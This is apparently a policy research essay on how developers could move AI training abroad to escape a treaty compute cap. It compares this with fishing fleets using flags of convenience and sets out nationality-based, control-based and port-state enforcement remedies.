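By November 2025, the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, were training models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Their servers used Nvidia's H20 chip, which the United States had stopped exporting to China that April. Tan adds that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia to train systems for finance and science, and that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000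 B200 chips.

Tan doubts that the smaller contracts matter much, because he thinks INF Tech's chips are enough to refine a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. He may be right about frontier models, but the draft treaty's ban starts far below the frontier, at 10^24 FLOP, and companies already sign rental contracts big enough to exceed that. Even if a Blackwell chip were no faster than an H100, INF Tech's 2,300 chips working half the time in a 16-bit format would perform about 1.1 × 10^18 operations a second and reach the threshold in about ten days. Tencent's 15,000 chips would take about a day and a half.

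Chinese data-centre professionals have a phrase for the usual arrangement, *wai xun nei tui*, which means roughly "train abroad, serve at home". Training a large model takes many of the best chips. Running the finished model for users takes less powerful ones, and China has plenty of those. It is short of high-end computing, according to experts Caijing interviewed. A developer can therefore train in Malaysia, bring the weights home and serve its Chinese customers from Chinese data centres. Not every company divides the work this way. Moonshot reportedly approached European data centres mainly for capacity to serve users but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

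### The Kimi K3 allegation and the rush for capacity

This practice became a diplomatic dispute after Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as well on benchmarks as the newest American models. On 22 July 2026, days after the release, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of breaking American export rules. He wrote that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had used GB300s, which are Blackwell chips, in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

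The two parts of that charge differ in legal weight. Selling Moonshot the servers would probably have broken the ban on supplying Blackwell chips to Chinese companies, but renting it time on another company's servers in Thailand would probably have been allowed under the rules at the time. Kratsios qualified the charge with "likely" and did not name Kimi K3 in it, although news reports connected the two. He also accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. Chow notes that Kratsios gave no evidence for this, and that researchers disagreed over whether there was enough time between the two models' releases to do it.

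The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reported that China rejected the accusations and insisted its AI industry had progressed independently. Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian credited that progress to technological self-reliance and international openness, and objected to using trade and technology as political tools. His published reply did not address the chips in Thailand. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to reporters' requests for comment at the time, so the public record does not establish where Moonshot trained the model or who owned the chips.

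A few days after Kratsios's post, BIS began reviewing how Chinese companies get access to Nvidia hardware overseas. According to Stanciuc, BIS staff were making one list of countries with black markets in smuggled chips and another of countries with chips that Chinese companies used remotely. The second list was unusual for an enforcement office because this remote use was not illegal.

In November, Bloomberg reported on documents that suggested a different route, in which Moonshot rented 32 servers with Nvidia's banned B300 chips inside China (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are genuine, the restricted chips reached the developer in China despite controls on physical goods that were designed to prevent this.

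The same month, Chinese companies rushed to secure foreign computing capacity, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report that relies on three unnamed people. The companies feared that a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive would lead Washington to restrict remote access to chips. A major Chinese cloud provider discussed locking in chips overseas, other companies contacted data-centre operators, and smaller laboratories considered doing the same. They were watching the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the Commerce Department power over cloud access. The House of Representatives had passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January, but the Senate had not taken it up. Four days after the Reuters report, the department issued its own rule requiring licences for large data centres that serve Chinese companies, according to *US curbs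 China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

A compute cap could set off a similar but larger rush. The Chinese companies had only days between the scandal and the new rule, but governments would probably negotiate a treaty in public for years, and developers could use that time to sign long leases in states that seemed unlikely to join.

The Chinese case is good evidence that a developer can keep its staff and customers at home while it trains abroad, but weaker evidence about how developers would respond to a treaty, because the government that objected was foreign. The US government could not easily punish engineers in Beijing or close Moonshot's Chinese business. If a developer defied a treaty its own state had joined, that state would have a duty to act and could reach the developer's managers, bank accounts and offices.

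The companies also went where Nvidia could lawfully send its scarce chips, rather than simply to the nearest or cheapest data centre. Until the November rule they could legally rent in the United States too, but Tan thinks they preferred other countries because American intelligence agencies have more power to collect information there than abroad. A state that promised developers privacy from inspectors might attract them for the same reason.

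### Foreign law on Saudi soil

Saudi Arabia has proposed an arrangement in which a data centre on its territory would operate under another state's law. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation in April 2025. A hub would be a data centre, or a physically separate part of one, and Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes three types:

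| Type of hub | Who uses it | Whose law governs |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, the "guest country" | The guest country's, under an agreement with Saudi Arabia |
| Extended | An operator and its subscribers | The guest country's, under an agreement with Saudi Arabia |
| Virtual | Customers of a Saudi provider | That of the approved foreign state where the customer has its home or is incorporated |

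People often call such sites data embassies. The draft is not in force. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, another law firm's guide, notes that the draft, despite its title, concerns data hosting and does not regulate AI systems.

Like a ship, a virtual hub is governed by law from somewhere other than its location. But a flag of convenience lets a shipowner avoid the home state's law, while a virtual hub is meant to keep that law in place. Suppose the United States had joined a treaty with a compute cap and Saudi Arabia had not. An American developer in a Saudi virtual hub would still be under American law, possibly including the cap, so an ordinary Saudi data centre would be a better way to avoid it.

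A developer might still be able to use a hub like a flag of convenience in two ways. First, the draft refers to the state where a customer is incorporated, so an American company could form a subsidiary in a permissive state that Saudi Arabia had approved and rent through it. Second, in an extended hub, the guest country's law governs the operator's services, apparently even for subscribers from elsewhere. A guest country with no limit on training could then offer its law to customers of any nationality, much as an open registry offers its flag. Both depend on which states Saudi Arabia chooses to deal with.

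Enforcement would be a problem even in a hub that kept American law. American officials could not enter a building in Riyadh without permission, and the host would have little reason to check compliance with a foreign rule for them. If Saudi Arabia itself joined the treaty, however, the hub law would not excuse a breach, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a state from using its own law to justify breaking a treaty.

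### Computing at sea

In 2023 Del Complex, a self-described "Alternate Reality Corporation" that appears to be fictional, advertised barges that would each carry 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips into international waters, "free from regulatory oversight", with armed guards and a claim to statehood. Tom's Hardware's *Del Complex Proposes Floating AI Data Centers in the Ocean* concluded that the company did not seem to be a real business.

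The plan would not work in law either. If the barge flew a flag, it would be a ship like any other, and the developer would literally be choosing a flag of convenience. If it flew none, it would be stateless, and other states could take enforcement action against it. Either way, it would still need chips, spare parts and a data connection from suppliers on land.

Commercial projects have more ordinary aims. Karpowership, a Turkish company that builds floating power plants, plans to build data centres in shipyards because it expects to avoid the permit delays that slow construction on land in places like the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Power-Barge Firm Plans Floating Data Centers to Meet AI Demand* (2025). A platform moored in a harbour would still be under the law of the coastal state, but its owner could tow it to another country if that law changed. A large floating fleet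 would therefore make data centres harder to regulate by territory.

### Does regulation decide where developers train?

Developers could move training abroad in these ways, but it is less clear how often regulation would make them do so. AI companies tend to suggest that it would. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's submission to a British consultation on copyright, which named regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost and ease of compliance as factors in where companies train models. It also cites a survey by the industry group Tech Nation in which 43% of British founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad.

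Such statements are weak evidence, because a company that wants lighter rules benefits from threatening to leave whether or not it means to go. Considering a move is also much easier than making one, and a firm can move its headquarters without moving any training. Anthropic warned the American government in 2025 that developers might have to relocate overseas, but it attributed this to a shortage of energy. The companies in the Chinese case also moved to get something they lacked at home.

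*Mutually Assured Deregulation* replies that good regulation need not slow companies down or drive them out. It cites research by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's weakness in technology mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. It also cites Britain's "regulatory sandbox", in which financial firms test products under supervision. The sandbox cut the average time to authorisation by 40%, and firms that completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. The investment figure may partly reflect selection, since firms good enough to pass the tests might have attracted more money anyway.

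The article concedes that badly designed rules cause harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and many small banks stopped offering mortgages or credit lines. But this example shows rules burdening businesses, not causing them to relocate. A small-town bank has to stay near its customers, whereas an AI developer can serve its customers from a model trained on another continent.

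The reply is fairly convincing against the claim that any safety rule will make all AI companies leave a country, but much less convincing about a compute cap. The rules in its examples let a firm carry on once it has met their conditions, and clear conditions can even save the firm time. A cap forbids any training run above it, so clearer rules or faster administration would not help a developer that wanted to exceed it.

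Chinese developers have experienced both kinds of pressure. A security assessment under China's 2023 rules on generative AI delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months. Training abroad would not have avoided the delay, because the rules applied to services for the Chinese public wherever the training took place. American export controls withheld the best chips from China. Some training runs became impractical there but remained possible in Malaysia or Japan, so companies moved the work. A compute cap that covered only some countries would give developers the same reason to move training to the others.

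## Laws that follow the company instead of the place

A state can make laws for its own citizens and companies wherever they are, so its laws can still apply to a developer that trains AI abroad. Governments have used this power against fishing companies that relied on foreign flags to avoid regulation, with mixed results.

### Grounds for regulating conduct abroad

International law lets a state regulate conduct with which it has a recognised connection. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a study of who runs data centres outside the United States, describes the main kinds of connection. The territorial principle covers conduct on a state's soil and conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects there. The nationality principle covers the state's own people and companies, even when they act abroad. The protective principle covers some foreign threats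 to the state's security.

A country can pass a law that follows its companies abroad, but it cannot enforce that law on foreign soil. If an American court fined a Californian company for a training run in Malaysia, it would have to collect the money in the United States. Enforcement therefore depends on the ties that the company and its people have to that country, such as bank accounts or a wish to keep living there.

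On the high seas, only the flag state has authority over a ship, with few exceptions. In the Norstar case, Italy broke the law of the sea by applying its own rules to a foreign tanker's refuelling there. No comparable rule protects a data centre on land. If an American developer rents machines in Malaysia from a Japanese operator and an engineer in Canada starts the run, Malaysia can claim jurisdiction because the machines are on its territory, the United States and Japan because the companies are American and Japanese, and Canada because part of the conduct happens on its soil. Any of the four that has joined a treaty with a compute cap has some legal basis for acting.

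Jurisdiction based on effects would be harder to defend than jurisdiction based on nationality, which fisheries law relies on to regulate vessel owners. A training run on its own involves no sales and causes no injury abroad, so a distant state would have to argue that the risk from the finished model is already a substantial effect.

### Reaching the owner on land

FAO's *International Plan of Action* (2001) asks every state to do what it can to ensure that its nationals do not support or engage in IUU fishing. It also asks states to help one another identify the operators and beneficial owners of the vessels, and to discourage their nationals from registering vessels in states that neglect their duties as flag states. Under the plan, states should also avoid subsidising offenders and set penalties that take away the profit. The plan is voluntary and leaves the flag state with primary responsibility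 on the high seas.

The European Union (2008) made much of this binding in Regulation 1005/2008, which has applied since January 2010. Article 39 forbids EU nationals to support or engage in IUU fishing, including as crew, operators or beneficial owners of vessels on the EU's list of illegal vessels. The maximum fine must be at least five times the value of the catch, or eight times for a repeat offence within five years.

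A later amendment bars EU operators from owning or managing any fishing vessel under the flag of a state that the EU has listed as non-cooperating. Existing owners have two months to ask for their vessel's removal from that state's register. Authorities don't have to prove illegal fishing, because the choice of flag is the offence. A treaty on AI training could similarly bar companies from owning large chip clusters in certain countries that haven't joined it, so investigators would not have to prove what the chips had computed.

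The rules on disclosure are weaker. Article 40 only requires member states to "encourage" nationals to report their interests in foreign-flagged vessels. According to Open Ownership's *Using beneficial ownership information in fisheries governance*, fisheries have been considerably slower than public procurement or the extractive industries to move towards disclosing beneficial owners.

### Spain and the toothfish companies

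In January 2015 a New Zealand patrol boat approached the Kunlun, which was fishing for toothfish in the Southern Ocean under the flag of Equatorial Guinea. Spanish inspectors linked it and three other ships to Vidal Armadores, a family company in Galicia. In a second operation, they linked the Thunder, the trawler that sank off São Tomé, to other Spanish companies. ClientEarth's *The Spanish legal process for prosecuting illegal fishing* (2019) gives the results:

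| | Operation Sparrow I | Operation Sparrow II |
|---|---|---|
| Ships | Kunlun, Yongding, Songhua, Tiantai | Thunder, Tchaw |
| Penalised | 9 companies, 7 people | 3 companies, 8 people |
| Fines | €17.84 million | €8.26 million |
| Ban from fishing | 5 to 23 years | 11 to 12 years |
| Ban from subsidies | 5 to 26 years | 12 to 14 years |

Spanish law holds people and companies responsible for offences they commit through other companies they control. The ministry could therefore penalise the people and companies at the Spanish end of the network, even though foreign companies stood between them and the ships. Sea Shepherd Global's *Vidal Armadores Fined Over 17 Million Euros* reports that the seven individuals were fined €8.65 million of the €16.75 million total in the first case that punished running the fleet. A one-ship company could not protect the individuals' own assets from these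 fines.

The fines may still have been too small. Investigators estimated that the Vidal group made more than €10 million a season from toothfish, and MercoPress (2017) reported a total of €100 million since 2006. If those figures are right, the first set of fines amounted to less than two seasons' profit. The owner's loss L was far below the gain G over the life of the business, although the long fishing bans add to L.

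Prosecutors charged six people linked to the group with environmental crimes, money laundering, forgery and involvement in a criminal group, but in December 2016 Spain's Supreme Court ruled that Spanish courts had no jurisdiction over the case. Spanish criminal law normally applies to citizens abroad only if their conduct is also a crime where they commit it, and the court found that this condition was not met on the high seas. The money laundering charge also failed because it depended on an underlying crime.

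One judge, Antonio del Moral García, dissented. He argued that the ship's flag determined which law applied because the fishing took place on board. He also argued that the court had not explained why it also dismissed forgery charges that did not appear to concern acts outside Spain. Applying the flag state's law would have avoided treating the high seas as a place without law. But it might also have made the case depend on what Equatorial Guinea chose to punish, and owners pick such flags partly because those states punish little.

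The ministry had imposed its fines under a separate administrative procedure. According to ClientEarth, the Supreme Court's ruling had not affected them as of July 2019. ClientEarth also urged the authorities to make sure offenders paid in full and on time.

A compute cap could run into the same obstacle as the criminal case. A training run in a country that has no cap and hasn't joined the treaty would break no local law. A home state that, like Spain, requires the conduct to be a crime in both places could not prosecute its citizens for it. Spanish law makes an exception where a treaty removes that requirement. An AI treaty should therefore require parties to punish their nationals for training above the cap even where the host state allows it.

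### Who operates data centres abroad

A treaty state can also act through the data-centre operator, which controls the machines no matter who the customer is. The United States and China already have laws that compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad.

To estimate how far such power could extend, Richardson and colleagues compiled a dataset of 775 data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. They used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look for projects in each country, and checked the details by hand against news reports, government announcements and industry sources. The projects, some of them only planned, represent about $360 billion of investment.

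| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% |
| From the host country, other than China | 10% | 11% |
| From another foreign country | 12% | About 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

Most projects do not disclose how many chips they have, so the study uses investment as a proxy for computing capacity. This assumes that twice the money buys twice the computing, but construction and imported equipment cost more in some countries than in others, and large buyers get discounts.

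The study presents its figures as an initial estimate. Public sources miss sensitive projects, especially in China, and the data end in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent growth in places such as Johor. American companies operate 48% of the investment in the sample if none of the unidentified operators is American, and 84% if all of them are.

Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is on American soil. The United States could then claim jurisdiction over roughly 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or 76%, of the total. A developer trying to escape a cap would look for capacity outside that share. About 47% of the investment in the sample, or $170 billion, had no identified American or Chinese operator. India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa all had large projects of this kind.

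A developer would need very little of that capacity to break the draft treaty's cap. A training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 1,300 H100s running at 50% utilization for 90 days, and the chips would cost roughly $40 million at 2025 prices. Control over operators could make it difficult to find somewhere to do very large runs, while runs a few times over the cap would still be easy to place.

### What the draft treaty says about jurisdiction

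Article I of the draft by Scher and colleagues requires each party to prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". Article IV, which contains the cap, forbids a party to conduct a training run above the threshold or to permit one by "any entity within its jurisdiction". The draft defines twenty terms but does not define "jurisdiction".

The wording of Article I favours reading "jurisdictions" as more than territory, since the word would otherwise add little to "borders". If it includes authority based on nationality, the cap covers an American company that rents machines in a non-party country under its own name. On the narrow reading, where it means only territory, a party need not stop its companies from training abroad.

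A foreign subsidiary is a more difficult case, because a company formed in a non-party normally has that state's nationality. The draft does not settle how to treat it. A government that wanted to stop the run could point out that the parent's managers ordered and paid for it from home. It could also cite Article II, which presumes that unauthorised training beyond the Article IV limits aims at superintelligence, and Article I, under which parties must not permit activities that materially advance towards it. A government that wanted to protect its developer could answer that the subsidiary conducted the run and was never within its jurisdiction.

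Article VIII(4), which deals with research, is clearer. It bars parties from assisting prohibited research, including by funding, hosting or supervising it or by providing chips. In their notes, Scher and colleagues apply this to a company in one state that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Each state is responsible for preventing the part that happens under its authority. But Article VIII(4) covers research, such as work on more efficient training methods. Training a larger model with known methods would not obviously count as research, and Article IV has no similar paragraph.

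The gap is odd, given that Article XII would let parties sabotage or even bomb chip clusters in a country outside the treaty as a last resort. They should at least have a clear duty to fine the parent company first.

### A rule based on control

The simplest fix would be to extend the list in Article VIII(4) to training. Each party would forbid anyone under its authority from conducting, ordering, funding, staffing or hosting a training run above the cap anywhere in the world, or from letting a company they control do so. As in Spain, the duty would fall on the parent company, so the home state would not have to treat the foreign subsidiary as its national.

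The rule would need a definition of control that shareholders could not easily avoid. The European Union's anti-money-laundering law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), offers a model. Its Article 51, as reproduced in Better Regulation's *Identification of beneficial owners for legal entities* (2024), defines a company's beneficial owners as the people who have an ownership interest in it or control it, directly or indirectly. The article requires a separate check for control "via other means", whether or not anyone has an ownership interest.

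For example, a developer might own only 40% of a company in a country outside the treaty but supply its code and engineers and have the exclusive right to the finished model. A test based on majority ownership would not cover this arrangement, but a test of actual control probably would. A pension fund with a 30% stake and no say over training should not face the same penalty as the developer. The treaty could require both to disclose their stakes but assign responsibility for the run only to those who had control or knowingly helped.

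The two approaches would treat training above the cap in a non-party differently:

| Who carries out the run | Present Article IV | Control-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| A party's company, on rented machines | Probably covered | Covered |
| Its foreign subsidiary | Unclear | Covered through the parent |
| A foreign customer of a party's data-centre operator | Unclear, since the customer conducts the run | Covered through the operator |
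| A foreign company with engineers working from a party | Unclear | Covered through the engineers |
| A foreign company with no owners, staff or suppliers in any party | Not covered | Not covered |

Fines would also have to exceed the benefit of the training run. The EU's method of basing fines on a multiple of the catch's value is hard to copy, because nobody knows what a model is worth on the day its training ends. A multiple of the computing cost would be easier to calculate, but it might be too low for a very successful model, so the law could add a share of later revenue.

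### Limits of the approach

A host state can pass a law that conflicts with the home state's, such as one forbidding data centres on its territory to disclose records to foreign governments or cut off customers on their orders. The European Union, for example, has forbidden European companies since 1996 to comply with certain American sanctions. An operator facing contradictory orders may obey the government that can seize its buildings. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate its claims with host countries.

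Evidence is also hard to get. Spain had help from New Zealand, Australia, Cape Verde, Belize and Interpol, but companies and their workers still obstructed its investigation and destroyed documents, and it fined them about €1.09 million. Spanish authorities must open a case within two years of a serious infringement, or three years of a very serious one, and finish within nine months. ClientEarth thinks these limits often make international cases impossible.

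A developer's home state would have some advantages, because emails, payroll records and code may be on computers within its reach. But the logs from the training machines would be in the host state, which has no duty to share them. The draft treaty offers whistleblowers asylum and protection from retaliation, and an engineer who helped run the training could supply much of the evidence the inspectors lack.

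Founders can also change nationality. A law could cover residents as well as citizens and continue to apply for some years after a person leaves, but a government would struggle to enforce it against someone with no assets or family in the country. Taking a whole laboratory abroad is harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. A founder would have to persuade enough of them to emigrate, and those who stayed would still be under the home state's law.

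A home state may also be reluctant to investigate its own companies. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Pirate fleet owner convicted of fish fraud*, Spain and the EU had given the Vidal family's companies at least €8.2 million in subsidies since the mid-1990s, although other countries had repeatedly fined the group or its affiliates. Spain changed its approach after the EU required member states to control their nationals, and it strengthened its fisheries law in 2014. FAO's *Checklists and Technical Guidelines to Combat Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated (IUU) Fishing* (2026) still groups duties under coastal, flag and port states and has no separate chapter for the owner's home state.

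Governments may be even more reluctant to punish a leading AI developer than a fishing company, because the developer can bring far more money and military advantage. Under the draft treaty, other parties could complain to the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. But the council would act only by consensus, so either country could block a challenge inspection or a finding against itself.

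## Inspection and refusal in port, and the AI equivalent

A country with a fishing port can act against a foreign trawler without help from the flag state or the owner's home state, because the crew has to land its catch somewhere and the port is in the country's own territory.

### Acting without the flag state

International law generally gives a foreign fishing vessel no right to enter a port except in distress. A government that turns one away is withholding a service, and it doesn't have to claim authority over what the crew did at sea. Italy, which lost the Norstar case, would have had a much stronger legal position if it had only refused the tanker a berth.

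A port state can also turn away a ship whose fishing broke no rule binding its flag state, even if no court could easily convict the captain. The Port State Measures Agreement, a 2009 treaty in force since 2016, allows this because it uses FAO's definition of IUU fishing, which includes such unregulated fishing. Inspecting a moored ship is also safer and cheaper than searching the high seas for one, as Dialogue Earth's *The treaty that aims to end illegal fishing, explained* points out.

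### One trawler and the Port State Measures Agreement

Suppose a trawler wants to land 200 tonnes of toothfish in a country that has joined the Agreement. The trawler flies the flag of a state outside CCAMLR, the Antarctic fisheries body.

Article 7 of the *Agreement on Port State Measures* (2009), in an unofficial text from the Centre for International Law, requires a country to publish a list of the ports that foreign fishing vessels may ask to enter. Each port must, as far as possible, be able to carry out inspections. Under Article 8, the captain has to request entry in advance and supply information about the ship, its licences and its catch. Countries ask for 59 hours' notice on average.

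The port state then decides under Article 9 whether to let the trawler in. It must refuse entry if it has sufficient proof of IUU fishing, in particular if a regional fisheries body has listed the trawler as an illegal vessel. It may instead admit the trawler solely to inspect it and take other action at least as effective as refusal. The crew still can't land fish, refuel or get repairs, except for services essential for safety or health.

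If the trawler isn't on any list, the port will probably let it in. Article 12 requires only enough inspections to achieve the treaty's aim, and gives priority to vessels that another port has refused or that officials have clear grounds to suspect. Under Article 13, inspectors examine the fish, the nets and other gear, and the documents on board. They must try to avoid delaying the ship or spoiling its catch.

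Article 11 lists the grounds on which the port state must refuse a vessel landing, processing, fuel and repairs. One is that the vessel lacks a fishing licence that its flag state or a coastal state requires. The port state can also ask the flag state to confirm that the crew caught the fish within the regional body's rules, and must refuse the vessel if the flag state doesn't confirm this within a reasonable time.

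Another ground is more useful against the toothfish trawler. If officials have reasonable grounds to believe that the trawler took part in IUU fishing, its operator has to show that it acted consistently with the relevant conservation measures, so the port state doesn't have to prove where each fish came from.

Article 15 requires the port state to send the inspection results to the flag state and, as appropriate, to other affected states, regional bodies and FAO. If the inspection gives clear grounds for believing that the trawler engaged in IUU fishing, Article 18 requires the port state to refuse it services. The treaty leaves fines and confiscation to national law. The trawler may therefore leave without refuelling but with its 200 tonnes of fish still aboard, while officials in other ports receive a warning.

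Under Article 4, joining the Agreement does not bind a state to the measures of a regional body it doesn't belong to. A reluctant port state outside CCAMLR could use this to argue for accepting the toothfish.

### Inspecting merchant ships

Port inspections of merchant ships are mainly meant to get faults repaired. Inspectors normally start with the certificates and look more closely if the papers or the ship's condition raise doubts. They detain a ship with serious faults until the owner fixes them. The owner pays for the repairs and loses income while the ship is idle, and the detention counts against the ship's flag. In 2025, US Coast Guard inspectors repeatedly found problems with fire safety, lifesaving equipment, safety management, certificates and pollution prevention, according to Steamship Mutual's *USCG publishes 2025 Port State Control Annual Report* (2026), a marine insurer's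 notice.

MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, requires its parties to apply its rules to ships from states that haven't joined, as necessary to ensure that those ships get no more favourable treatment than the parties' own. An owner therefore gains little by registering a ship in a state outside the treaty if the ship has to call at ports in states that have joined. A treaty on AI training could include the same clause for models trained in states that haven't joined.

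### Who takes part, and how thoroughly

On 7 September 2026, FAO counted 86 parties to the Port State Measures Agreement. They represent 110 FAO members, because the European Union counts as one party. Almost three-quarters of coastal states now take part.

China joined the treaty on 16 April 2025 (Dialogue Earth, *China joins major treaty to curb illegal fishing*). In its first year it designated 23 ports and began inspecting foreign vessels, according to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. China has the world's ten busiest fishing ports, but Chinese vessels make more than 99% of the visits to them, so its membership probably matters more for the ships it sends abroad. China accounted for 38% of the world's distant-water fishing effort in 2015–2017 (Le Billon, Ladefoged and Sumaila, 2026, *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets*). Foreign ports could already inspect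 those ships, but China must now require them to cooperate and must investigate reports that they have fished illegally.

In late 2024, 61 parties answered a survey about how they apply the treaty. FAO's *Results of the 2024 questionnaire* (2025) includes these figures:

| Practice | Share of responding parties |
|---|---|
| Have designated ports | 89% |
| Require an advance request for entry | 98% |
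| Have measures to refuse entry on sufficient proof of IUU fishing | 83% |
| Have actually refused entry on that ground | 24% of the 83% |
| Send inspection results to the flag state | 61% |
| Have refused the use of a port after an inspection | 18% |

Only about a fifth of the parties have ever refused entry because they had proof of illegal fishing. Suspect vessels may avoid the other parties' ports, or officials there may not look hard enough, but the survey can't show which. The reporting gap is harder to excuse, since Article 15 requires every party to send the results of every inspection to the flag state.

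A global online exchange for inspection reports has operated since 2023. By June 2026 it held about 4,300 reports on 1,250 vessels, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *1 international treaty has helped fight illegal fishing for a decade* (2026). That is about a fifth of the 22,000 inspections that parties carry out each year. Some parties share reports through national or regional systems instead, but a port official who checks only the global exchange will miss most earlier inspections.

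### Evidence that port control works

*Leveraging port state measures to combat illegal, unreported, and unregulated fishing* (Selig, Wabnitz and colleagues, 2025) compares how vessels behaved in the five years before and after the Agreement took effect. It uses satellite data on high-seas fishing vessels larger than 300 gross tons and estimates catches from engine power and hours spent fishing.

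Between 2016 and 2021, the distance vessels had to travel to land fish in a non-party nearly doubled, and the share of the estimated catch they landed in parties doubled, according to *More scrutiny of domestic fishing fleets at ports*, a summary from the lead author's institution, the Stanford Center for Ocean Solutions.

Both changes follow partly from the growth in membership. When a country joins, the nearest non-party port may be further away, and landings in the new member start to count as landings in a party, even if no vessel changes its route. The longer distance still makes inspection harder to avoid. But the study measured where vessels landed their fish and did not directly measure how much of that fish was illegal.

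In *IUU safe havens or PSMA ports*, Hosch, Miller and colleagues assessed the risk that port states would receive illegal fish. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Port State Measures Agreement Implementation Improves* (2026) summarises the latest version of their index, which Pew commissioned. The index averages scores from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk) on indicators such as corruption and visits by vessels on illegal-fishing lists. The global average fell about 6%, from 2.40 in 2017 to 2.25 in 2023.

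Some of that fall comes from how the index is calculated. Its "internal" score, which fell from 2.30 to 2.12, describes the port state itself and includes whether it has joined the Agreement, so joining lowers the score even if nothing changes in port. The "external" score mostly describes the vessels that arrive, and it fell only from 2.48 to 2.40, about 3%. The tracking data also went from covering about half of fishing voyages to three-quarters, which makes the two years harder to compare.

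Risk also fell for non-parties. Pew Charitable Trusts suggests this may be because regional fisheries bodies adopted their own port rules, as 13 of the largest have now done. If so, comparing parties with non-parties understates the effect of port controls, because many non-parties also apply some of them.

Estimates of the illegal catch don't show whether the Agreement is working either. Le Billon and colleagues put the illicit trade in marine fish at 7.7 to 14 million tonnes a year for 2005–2014 and 8.4 to 15.4 million for 2015–2019. The ranges overlap too much to show a trend, and the second period ended before China and many other countries had joined the Agreement. Dawn Borg Costanzi of Pew, later one of Selig's co-authors, said in 2022 that "we don't really know" whether the Agreement was reducing IUU fishing.

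Port control has made avoiding inspection more expensive and has probably deterred some vessels, but nobody has shown how much illegal fishing it has prevented.

### Ports of convenience and carrier ships

A port of convenience is a port where weak rules or lax inspection let vessels land suspect fish. The Hosch index shows that high-risk vessels tend to visit such ports and that the risk is greatest in Asia and the Near East.

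The hypothetical trawler from the owner's calculation shows why a few of these ports can matter so much. Under a non-member's flag, its owner made an extra $2.1 million a season by ignoring a catch limit. Suppose refusals elsewhere force the trawler to sail ten extra days each way to a port of convenience, burning $7,000 of fuel a day. The extra fuel costs $140,000, and the crew loses a fifth of its fishing time in a 100-day season, which cuts the gain G from $3.0 million to about $2.4 million. The owner still makes about $1.4 million more than by obeying the limit (2.4 − 0.4 − 0.14 − 0.5 = 1.36).

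Refrigerated carrier ships make the detour even cheaper. A carrier collects the catch at sea, so the trawlers can keep fishing. If it burns twice as much fuel as a trawler and serves ten of them, the same detour costs each trawler only $28,000 in fuel. The Agreement also covers carriers, but inspectors have to work out which vessel caught which fish in a mixed cargo.

Le Billon and colleagues report that vessels under suspicion are more likely to enter strict ports after meeting a carrier, presumably because they have already offloaded the suspicious fish. High-risk carriers under flags of convenience tend to visit ports with little monitoring capacity. Transfers at sea can keep a fishing vessel away from port inspectors for months or even years.

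Parties differ greatly in their capacity to inspect vessels. Those in the Southwest Pacific inspect 93% of the foreign vessels that enter their designated ports, while those in Europe inspect 12%. A low percentage can be reasonable where traffic is heavy and officials choose which vessels to inspect by risk, but some countries lack trained inspectors, money or adequate laws. Over two-thirds of the parties to which the question applied told FAO they had received outside help.

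Governments may also fear losing business. Thailand tightened its port controls from 2016, partly under pressure from the European Union, and vessel visits stayed fairly stable from 2014 to 2019, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Stronger port controls do not hurt revenue, study shows* (2024). But Thailand is a major centre for processing tuna, so vessels had a strong reason to keep coming. A port that offers little besides cheap fuel might lose more visits.

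### The gap for domestic vessels

The Agreement's inspection procedure applies to foreign vessels, which made 2.65% of the port visits in the Hosch data in 2023. Article 20 requires a country's measures for its own vessels to be at least as effective, but doesn't require the same inspections. Pew Charitable Trusts considers this part of the treaty largely neglected.

That percentage exaggerates the gap for high-seas fishing, because it includes boats that fish close to home. In the Selig study of large high-seas vessels, foreign vessels made about a third of port visits in 2021. But the domestic share grew there too, from 45% of visits in 2015 to 66% in 2021, and domestic ports' share of the estimated catch rose from 31% in 2016 to 46% in 2021.

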